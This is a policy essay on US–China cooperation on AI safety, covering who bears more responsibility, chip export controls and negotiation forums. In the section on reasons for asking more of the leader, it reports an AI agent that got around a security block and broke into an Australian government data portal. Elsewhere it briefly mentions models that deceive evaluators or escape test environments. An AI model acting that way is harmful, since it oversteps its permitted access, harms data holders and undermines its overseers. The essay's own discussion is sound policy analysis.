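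With global coordination, the two countries would slow down together, but American export controls would stay in place. China would be accepting a limit on its progress on top of the restrictions it already faces, while the United States would give up only speed. The Korea Times' opinion piece suggests another order, with the slowdown first to allow time to develop ways of verifying it. Both governments would then have to begin by trusting each other, which is the hardest thing to ask of them at present.

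As a smaller first step than a slowdown, Chan wants each government to recognise how the other sees the risks of AI, and then to look for threats that worry both. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told AP before the September summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that the presidents could allow for progress by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Neither side has to go first, and neither loses anything if the other is insincere, but this approach wouldn't delay any models.

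The effect of a negotiated slowdown would depend on how the governments defined it. If both countries agreed to halve their pace, the gap would stay at 4.7 points, but China would need eight months to cover it instead of four, so the Chinese complaint about freezing the ranking would be fair. They could instead agree on a ceiling, a level of capability that no model may pass until its developer can show that it is safe. The United States would reach the ceiling first and have to stop, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached it too. If the ceiling were set at today's American level and China kept its current pace, the American lead would be gone in four months. Although either rule would apply to both countries on the same terms, Chinese negotiators would probably insist on the ceiling and American negotiators on the equal cut.

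## Does the state with the most advanced models bear greater responsibility?

Liu Chong, who heads a centre on technology and strategy at the Chinese think tank CICIR, argued in September 2026 that American companies should take the lead in disclosing AI risks. His reason was that many of the most advanced American models are closed, which increasingly worries people outside the companies. The Korean news agency Newspim reported his argument on 30 September, relying on an account in the South China Morning Post.

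Liu Chong wants American companies in particular to share information about risks, whereas most proposals for cooperation would bind both countries alike. His demand is fairly modest, since he accepts that neither country needs to share its core technology or model parameters.

Liu Chong also treats two complaints as one, about secrecy and about who has the most advanced models. If the problem is secrecy, the need for disclosure is the same for a closed model from Alibaba as for one from Anthropic, and smaller for an open-weight model from OpenAI. But if greater responsibility comes from having the most advanced models, the United States would bear it even if its companies published all their weights. Liu Chong doesn't have to choose between the two complaints because the strongest models are currently both American and closed, but anyone turning his demand into a rule would have to.

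### Who makes the claim and who avoids it

Chinese officials have mostly described responsibility as shared, and in the three statements below they did not assign more of it to the country that is ahead. In May foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, "as leading AI powers", needed to work together, according to China Daily (2026). On 9 September his colleague Mao Ning called both countries major AI powers while rejecting the American accusations of copying (Xinhua). A week later Guo said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", as quoted in Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

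Even CICIR has no single position on this. Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries lead side by side and are at the same stage of development. She agrees that whoever leads meets new risks first, but she counts both countries as leaders.

Chinese scholars outside CICIR divide responsibility in several ways. Xiao Qian assigns it to both countries. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, acknowledges that the United States leads in frontier models but still wants every duty to be reciprocal. A People's Daily interviewer suggested to Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance, that the more advanced a technology is, the greater the responsibility of those who use it. Xue replied that China was taking on responsibilities "commensurate with its technological development" (Pekingnology's translation).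 He saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present. Xue therefore accepts something close to Liu Chong's principle but applies it to his own country.

Chinese officials probably have good reasons not to claim that the leading state bears greater responsibility. They would have to say that the United States leads, which would strengthen the American case for writing the rules. They would also be committing China to greater responsibility if it ever moved ahead.

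American officials have an even more obvious reason not to ask more of the leader, since the extra obligations would fall on their own companies. When Bessent proposed the alert system in September, he called for transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", which ranks the two countries but asks the same of both (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants policymakers in both countries to attend to the risk that AI development outpaces human control. Amodei comes closest to asking more of the leader. American companies would act first under his plan, but only because their lead gives them time to spare.

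### Four reasons for asking more of the leader

The state with the most advanced models might bear greater responsibility because its companies create the newest risks, know the most about those risks, can best afford precautions, or gain the most from AI. These reasons support different duties, and each can stop applying while the others still hold.

The incidents of 2026 are the evidence that American companies create the newest risks. In October, the state broadcaster China Central Television gave details of the Australian breach. An OpenAI agent was collecting medical data in June when it met a security block. It found a way around the block, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The broadcaster called this the world's first case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own. If whoever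 introduces a danger should control it, American companies bear the most responsibility, at least for runaway agents.

But an older risk can be larger than the newest one. For example, an older hacking ability that anyone can download may do more damage than a new one that exists only in a laboratory. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a British commentary that discusses the attack on Hugging Face, treats what models can do as a more pressing question than which country makes the most advanced ones.

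The best argument for Liu Chong's demand is that a company that trains a new model usually learns what it can do before anyone else, and telling others costs the company much less than withdrawing the product. American companies already disclose more on one measure. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products.

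That finding has limits. The American Security Project presents Chinese investment in AI as part of a strategy for warfare, so it is not a neutral judge. A company could also publish detailed information and leave out its most worrying result. The review looked only at what companies tell the public. Under rules listed in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Chinese providers that detect illegal content or misuse of their models must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities, so Chinese officials may know a good deal that outsiders don't.

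Still, the review is a fair answer to the suggestion that closed American companies are the main ones withholding information. Outsiders can test an open-weight model's abilities themselves, but they can't learn from the weights what went wrong during training or which criminals have used the developer's own service. DeepSeek and Moonshot could disclose both as easily as OpenAI could.

Countries with more resources can take more precautions. By one estimate, American companies have about five times as much AI computing capacity as Chinese ones. If both countries had to use the same amount of computing power for safety tests, a requirement that took up 2 percent of American capacity would take up about 10 percent of China's. Requiring the same percentage from each would spread the burden more evenly, and the United States, as the richer country, would still do about five times as much testing.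 This argument depends on resources, so it would still apply to a rich country that had fallen behind in AI.

The last reason is that those who gain most from AI should pay most for its safety, much as a factory's owner pays for its safety equipment. American companies sell the best models and presumably earn the most from them. But Cai thinks China's strength lies in applying AI cheaply across manufacturing, health care, education and other fields. If she is right, China could eventually gain more economically even if the best models remain American.

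### What climate law and the nuclear treaty suggest

Governments have agreed to unequal duties before. In the UN climate convention of 1992, they accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries would act against global warming, but developed countries would take the lead, because they had produced most of the past emissions and had more money. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted binding targets to cut their combined emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no binding targets.

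A Chinese negotiator could propose an arrangement for AI like the one in climate agreements, with the United States acting first and paying more while China catches up. The comparison is attractive because rich countries had caused the climate problem, had gained from the industries responsible and could afford to address it. But AI differs from carbon dioxide in ways that affect whether the comparison holds.

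Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so emissions from 1950 still warm the planet. Published model weights are similar because people can go on using them indefinitely, whereas a closed model no longer harms anyone once its developer has switched it off. A record of past AI releases would therefore count more heavily against Meta and against the Chinese companies that publish their best models than against the developers of closed ones. Governments can measure emissions in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of a model.

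Developing countries argued in the climate talks that they needed cheap energy to escape poverty. China would struggle to make a similar argument about AI while its officials describe it as a leading power in the field and its best companies are only months behind American ones.

The most important difference between climate and AI agreements is how countries' efforts combine. If developed countries halve their emissions and the others keep theirs constant, total emissions fall. Safeguards against criminals don't add up like this, because a criminal can switch to whichever capable model is most permissive. Exempting the country with less advanced models would therefore defeat the purpose of an agreement on these safeguards. An exemption would do less harm to an agreement on runaway agents, since better control of American agents makes everyone safer whatever Chinese companies do.

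The climate talks also show how Americans might respond to an unequal duty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for developed countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. China later became the largest annual emitter, though the protocol still treated it as a developing country. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, all countries make pledges of their own choosing.

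The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, places the heavier immediate duties on countries without nuclear weapons. Only states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

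Americans who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading may prefer this approach because it lets the leading countries keep what they have. However, a similar cut-off for AI would probably put the United States and China on the same side again, so it would settle what the two could demand of India or Brazil but not what they owe each other. If the cut-off instead allowed only American companies to build the most capable models, China would have no reason to join.

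Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting nuclear programmes. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and fairly easy to count, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them with almost no effort. Inspectors can often distinguish a civilian reactor from a weapons programme, but the same AI model can write payroll software and break into a bank's computers.

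The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would also make a state with less advanced models cautious. The nuclear powers accepted no deadline for disarmament, and more than fifty years later all of them still have nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that accepted limits now in return for later American restraint would take a similar risk.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers a comparison with disease. The International Health Regulations show how this could work. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The rule is the same for all members, and the burden falls on whichever country has the outbreak. A similar rule for AI would not require anyone to decide which country was ahead.

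### A port attack with a partly copied model

The four reasons can conflict when an attack involves both countries. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model partly on the answers of a closed American model, then publishes the weights. A gang downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a container port in Indonesia for a week.

| Reason for asking more | Country with the greater duty | Why |
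|---|---|---|
| Created the risk | Unclear | An American company developed some of the abilities first, but a Chinese company made them available to anyone |
| Knew most about it | Depends on the subject | The Chinese company knew the published model, while the American company had probably studied the original abilities for longer |
| Could best afford precautions | United States | Its companies have more computing power and more experience of safety testing |
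| Gained most | Probably China | The Chinese company gained users and reputation from the release, while the American company may have lost customers |

In the first row, the American company's failure to stop the copying looks serious if the model learned nearly all its hacking skill from American answers, but it hardly mattered if the model learned only a little from them. There is no reliable way to measure that share, and each company would have a strong interest in the answer.

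The American company's knowledge might also have been of little use. If the Chinese company used false accounts to hide its copying, the American company might not have known that its model's answers had been used to train the new model. It could still have warned port operators about the kinds of attack its own model could carry out.

The third row also needs a qualification. The United States could better afford expensive precautions, but the cheapest effective one was probably to test the model properly before publishing it, and only the Chinese company could decide to do that. A general rule that the leading state bears more responsibility would assign the main duty to the United States here, even though a Chinese company had the last good chance to prevent the harm.

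It makes more sense to assign each duty separately, according to the reason for it. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model should tell defenders, because it knows first. A company that publishes a model's weights should test the model beforehand, because nobody can recall the weights. Richer countries should pay more towards defences for countries such as Indonesia, which had no part in building the models. On this basis, the United States would have to share more information and contribute more money, while China would have to take more care over publishing models.

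### Objections to a heavier duty for the leader

The American lead may not last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States still has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Chinese companies are also working on methods that could change which country leads. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

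A treaty that named the United States as the leader could be out of date within a year. The two governments could instead agree that whichever company first builds a model with a particular dangerous ability must report it to them. At first, most reports would probably come from American companies. If a Chinese company moved ahead in biology while American companies stayed ahead in hacking, each would report in its own field. Chinese negotiators would also have to limit their demands to duties they would accept for their own companies.

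This would also help with the problem that people measure leadership in different ways. Cai cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones, but ranked China first in AI papers, citations and patents. Negotiators from either country could use these figures to argue that the other leads. But not all of the figures bear on responsibility. Having more patents doesn't endanger anyone, and one extremely capable model may be more dangerous than twenty ordinary ones. For safety, the two governments need to know which models have crossed a given level of danger, which they can find out without agreeing on an overall ranking.

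American politicians are more worried that their country would lose its lead if it showed restraint. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected calls to delay a congressional recess to pass AI safeguards, saying that with hasty regulation the United States "will lose the race to China" (CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). His worry is reasonable if the leading state's duty is to slow down alone, since a follower could close the gap within months. It is a less convincing argument against disclosure, because a company can report that its agent escaped from a test and continue to train its next model at the same speed.

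However, disclosure can help competitors. If a company reports that its model has found a new kind of security flaw, they learn that this is possible, and perhaps where to look. Companies could reduce this risk by reporting the level of danger to governments first and publishing the details after defenders have repaired the flaw. The leader would lose some secrecy, but this seems fair if its models are the most likely to surprise everyone else.

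Finally, followers may treat the leader's duty as permission to wait. The Kyoto Protocol gave developing countries little reason to hurry towards targets of their own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with this better. It required developing countries to phase out the same chemicals as rich ones but gave them extra years to do it, and rich countries helped pay. Rich countries largely stopped making and using the main group, CFCs, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. In AI, the extra time could be the months a Chinese company needs to reach the level at which American companies had to act. Once it reached that level, it would have the same duty and would have to test a model before publishing it.

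There is a little evidence on whether Chinese companies wait. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading Western companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign, but did not think the others' absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance. Because these promises were voluntary, they are weak evidence of what the companies would do under a binding rule, but they suggest that Chinese companies may follow within months if they can do so through a Chinese institution.

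### Whether the leader may set the rules

Some Americans conclude the opposite, that their country's lead has earned it the right to set the rules. Bessent, for example, plans to spread American practices and values through AI models. He has also spoken of the "responsibilities of leadership", which could mean that the leader should accept heavier duties or that it should guide everyone else. His plan fits the second meaning better.

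The argument that the state with the most advanced models bears greater responsibility has some merit. People who have tested the most capable models know which dangers are real and which tests work, and rules written without their help could be useless. Other countries often adopt the leader's technical standards simply because they use its products.

Other states have reason to listen to the one that knows most about a danger, but that knowledge alone does not give it authority over them. If the United States set the rules, it would also be setting them for its own companies' main competitors. Cai accepts shared terms, common evaluation formats and exchanges on testing methods. She says that China cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard, or audits that expose model weights and training data. Her distinction is sensible, because China can use a good American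 test without accepting an American official's verdict on a Chinese model.

Chinese leaders openly reject the American claim. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (quoted in AP, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). In September he called for "consensus-based" governance, which Thorbecke takes to mean that the United States should not decide the rules alone (*AI armageddon looks different from China*). China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

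Sun Chenghao thinks the two countries agree that safety matters but disagree about how to balance it with development and who defines the rules. He told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, that several of the restrictions Amodei proposed could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but that they would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed Chinese progress.

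Giving one state both the right to set rules and the greater duty is easier to defend than giving it only one of them. If American officials claim authority because their companies are ahead, China can reasonably ask what those companies will disclose in return. If Chinese officials adopt Liu Chong's demand, Americans can reply that whoever takes on more of the work should have more say in how it is done. This may be another reason both governments prefer to speak of reciprocity in official talks.

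### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", which avoids the argument over which country has the most advanced models. Each government would regulate its own developers, whatever the other did, because it believes this is essential to its own security. Sheehan thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible now and would treat any that came about as a bonus.

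The two governments would still talk. They would share information about threats and testing methods to help each other make AI safer, and each would learn what the other was doing. If they don't know this, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume that the other has given up on safety to win the race. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, though the effects of real techniques are rarely so clear.

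Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, the Americans can ask detailed questions, and the answers will often show whether the officials have thought about the problem and done any work on it. He acknowledges that understanding a danger does not guarantee action. He would also refuse to trade safety measures for concessions on chips, because he expects a government to do the work badly if it acts only as a favour to another.

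Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, defends a similar division of labour with examples from biology. Countries made their own choices about genetically modified crops, gene editing and stem-cell research, and no single treaty governed them all. This is true, but modified crops also show the limits of national rules. Many governments, including China's, joined the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on moving living modified organisms across borders. A country can decide what its own farmers plant, but it needs other countries' help to control seeds from abroad, and open-weight models cross borders far more easily than seeds do.

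Chinese commentators have received Sheehan's idea well. Zheng Youde, writing in the business newspaper Yicai, presents it as a way for the two countries to learn from each other without making their institutions alike. He suggests comparing how they classify risks and test models. The approach fits Chinese policy because China would not have to submit to American rules.

Cooperation works only if each government sees the danger as its own. Chan doubts that Chinese policymakers expect a crisis soon, but there are signs of change. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and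 some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

Under the parallel approach, the leading country may still have to do more. If both governments regulated models according to how dangerous they are, the country with the most dangerous models would have more to regulate. Neither government would have to acknowledge being ahead or behind.

### What each country's law already requires

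Sheehan describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world. They started with control of online information and now include labels for AI-generated content and strict requirements for companion chatbots. The main rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that some of these services need a security assessment and a filing with the government before launch. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms.

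The AI Safety Governance Framework, the Chinese document that deals most directly with loss of control, is still only guidance. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It also calls for developers to check safety during training.

The United States imposes fewer duties at the national level. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security at the start of June, and two members of Congress from different parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft law at about the same time. The draft is not binding, and the accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

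The clearest binding duties come from California's SB 53, which applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in state bills and in other countries' rules. It also notes that the federal government wants a national law that would override state laws. Such a law could remove California's requirements or extend them nationwide.

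| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main binding source | National rules on generative AI | California's SB 53 |
| Who must comply | Companies offering services to the public in mainland China | Mainly large developers of frontier models |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing for some services | Published safety framework and a report on the model |
| Reports to government | Illegal content and misuse of models | Critical safety incidents |
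| Models used only inside the company | Largely outside the rules for public services | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Outside evaluators with continuing access during training | Not required | Not required |

The Chinese rules cover more companies and apply nationwide, but they concentrate on the content AI produces for the public. California's law is narrower and deals more directly with catastrophic risks. Each country therefore does more about the dangers that worry its politicians most. If the country with the most advanced models should do more, the obvious gap for the United States to close is that it has no national law on frontier models. China's rules leave out models that companies use only internally, and this gap will matter more as Chinese companies let AI do more of their research.

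Neither set of rules would clearly have prevented the attack on the Indonesian port. If the Chinese company also offered its model as a chatbot in China, it might have had to pass a security assessment, but that assessment is largely about content. If it only published the weights, the rules for public services might not have applied. The American company would probably have had nothing to report in California, because the copying relied on its model's answers rather than stolen weights. Each government could add a rule for such cases without waiting for the other. China could require tests for dangerous abilities before a company publishes weights, and the United States could require companies to report large-scale copying of their models to a national office.

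## Chip controls and the choice of forum

Either government could adopt such rules without settling who is to blame for the dangers of AI. Blame matters more in negotiations because it affects what each side thinks it is owed. American officials tend to describe export controls as protection against Chinese misconduct, so they see no reason to lift them in exchange for cooperation on safety. Chinese officials describe the controls themselves as the misconduct and see no reason to make concessions to have them removed.

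### What each delegation said in Geneva

At the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, the American delegation "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The White House spokesperson who announced this did not specify the kind of misuse. The Chinese delegation "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

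China could address the American complaint by changing how Chinese organisations use AI, but only the American government could lift the chip restrictions. A commentary in Project Syndicate that August said the American approach to the dialogue focused on concrete risks that the government could manage or regulate directly. Under that approach chips were a distraction, though China considered them part of what the dialogue should cover.

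The Chinese delegation was broader than some later accounts suggest. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator alongside the foreign ministry. This weakens the explanation that the talks failed partly because China sent diplomats to meet technical experts, although a list of ministries doesn't show how much their officials knew about AI. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so China's complaints about the controls reached a department that could act on them.

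Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test would be whether the talks continued (SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*). Geopolitechs expected a second round but noted that China might be linking AI governance to the chip dispute. The second round took place more than two years after the first.

### Why the talks lapsed

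It is unclear why the gap was so long. Xiao calls it remarkable but doesn't explain it. The chip dispute did get worse. In May 2024, ICAS, a think tank in Washington, reported that the United States had put some Chinese AI companies on its trade blacklist (ICAS, 2024). That December, after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

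In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would control sales of advanced chips worldwide. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American AI policy a "stumbling block" to other countries, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Trump's tariffs and Chinese limits on rare earths followed in April, and the two presidents did not reach a trade truce until late October.

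These events make the chip dispute a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, during the dispute. More than six months passed between the trade truce and the decision to restart the AI talks. The change of president probably mattered too, since Trump's government at first showed little interest in the talks.

### Keeping or tightening the controls

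Since then, the argument has been about linkage, or whether progress on safety should depend on concessions over chips. The news site Domino Theory reported that experts split over this as soon as news of the new talks broke in May 2026.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would close the gap in AI. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, because a larger lead would let the United States take the time to write good rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy paper. It expects that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will hurry their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate.

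Bessent told a New York audience in June that China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But the United States was also ahead in 2024, and the talks stopped anyway.

McGuire and Anthropic are right that a lead can buy time, and this doesn't require China's consent. The claim that a lead gives the United States leverage is weaker. American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If they mean it, they can threaten China with more controls but can't offer to relax existing ones.

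The position is weakest on how the safety talks would survive. Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic never explains why deeper engagement could withstand "sharper competitive denial". Chinese engineers are unlikely to speak frankly about their models' faults to people who say those models depend on theft.

### Loosening the controls in exchange for a safety agreement

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a pact on AI safety. He argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable.

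The argument for his view is that China would otherwise refuse limits on its AI models. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the restrictions are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". If China accepted limits on models while the restrictions stayed in place, it would lock in the American advantage, as Xin Qiang feared.

Mallaby and Remler can't both be entirely right about the chip controls. If the controls have achieved little, China would not give up much to have them lifted, but if they are the main obstacle to Chinese progress, lifting them would be a very large concession.

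The exchange would also be hard to reverse. Suppose the United States sold China 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise to test models before publishing their weights. If China dropped the promise after a year, the United States could stop further sales but could not get the chips back. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because the owner of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer.

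China may not want the chips the United States is willing to sell. Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, China declined to import the H200 in large volumes, preferring to support its own chip companies and rent computing power abroad. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China by mid-November.

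A president might also be unable to deliver looser controls. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for four chip measures in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. If Congress passed them, a concession Trump had made to Xi could become illegal.

### Keeping chips and safety in separate meetings

Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels, and Sheehan would refuse to trade safety measures for chips. If the two subjects are kept separate, a dispute over chips need not end the safety talks, and neither government can treat its own precautions as a favour to the other. This approach appeals to people who expect the chip dispute to last for years.

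Chip controls are difficult to keep out of the AI safety talks because the same officials handle both. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. RSIS (2024), the Singapore school of international studies, concluded after Geneva that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. Remler expects Chinese officials to bring up the controls even if they are not on the agenda. Giving the safety talks to a technical team would help, but that team would still report to leaders who care about chips.

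Xiao advises against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, because she thinks officials need a minimum of mutual confidence to make progress. The United States could follow this advice without removing any existing controls.

Even so, a rule against announcing restrictions immediately before a meeting would be awkward to follow when the two sides meet often. The presidents met on 19 November, their officials reportedly planned an AI round for the 27th, and the Miami summit is due to open on 14 December. If "immediately before" means two weeks, neither government could announce a restriction between 5 November and the summit except on 28 and 29 November. A government that expected new sanctions could also delay them by proposing more meetings. It might be more practical to apply the rule only to the AI rounds and to give the other side private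 notice of any urgent restriction.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule that ignored this advice. The department planned for the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Earlier controls mainly covered the chips themselves. The department had advised that the controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the data centre sent nothing to the customer, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to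 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

The limit on rented computing equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second without pause, 750 chips would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the training threshold in California's law. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing for smaller projects, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

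The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026)). If the United States blocked both sources completely and China replaced none of the loss, China would have about 40 percent less advanced computing power than forecast. Enforcement will probably fall well short of a complete block.

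Each government again blamed the other. The Commerce Department presented the rule as a response to Chinese evasion, saying it would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Guo called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

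The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, but that Trump's courtship of Xi and some advisers' doubts had held it up. Trump said that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and that neither view was right or wrong. Officials called the controls non-negotiable, but concern for the relationship with China had evidently delayed them.

### What the Shenzhen meeting says about linkage

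Three days after the announcement, the presidents met as planned. According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

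China therefore did not refuse all talk of AI safety while the controls were tightening, which counts against the strongest version of the case for loosening them. The meeting is weaker evidence that AI safety can be kept separate from chip controls, because the military understanding did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want, and neither put it in a written statement. Exchanging testing methods would require more, since experts would have to meet repeatedly and discuss weaknesses.

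Chinese leaders also had reasons for restraint that had little to do with AI. They wanted to preserve the trade truce, and Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a major party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce for now, but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

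Without the rule, the presidents might have put the military understanding in writing, or they might have done exactly the same. The meeting doesn't show what China would have offered in exchange for looser controls, because the United States didn't propose loosening them. The working talks are a better test, because officials can let them stall quietly while the presidents stay friendly. Washington gave those talks another difficult start on 25 November, two days before the planned AI round, by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, VOA reported.

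### Talks between two countries or among many

The choice of forum also affects what each government can get. China already wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance at the time of the Geneva talks, which SecurityWeek noted could sideline the United States. In Shenzhen, Trump widened his opposition from "globalist regulation" to "anything to control or stifle SI", The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. Yet according to Mint, Fox News reported the same day that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he mainly objects to other countries writing the rules.

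China has also set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Xi has offered BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, a shared cloud platform and a community for open-source AI. The United States is courting partners too. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced more than $85 million for AI in the region through the Quad, which joins the United States with Japan, India and Australia.

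In talks between the two countries, each can raise its complaint without having to satisfy anyone else. They can keep sensitive details private, and an incident channel needs only the two of them to take part. China also gains recognition as an equal. But these talks exclude Malaysia and Brazil, even though the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to them.

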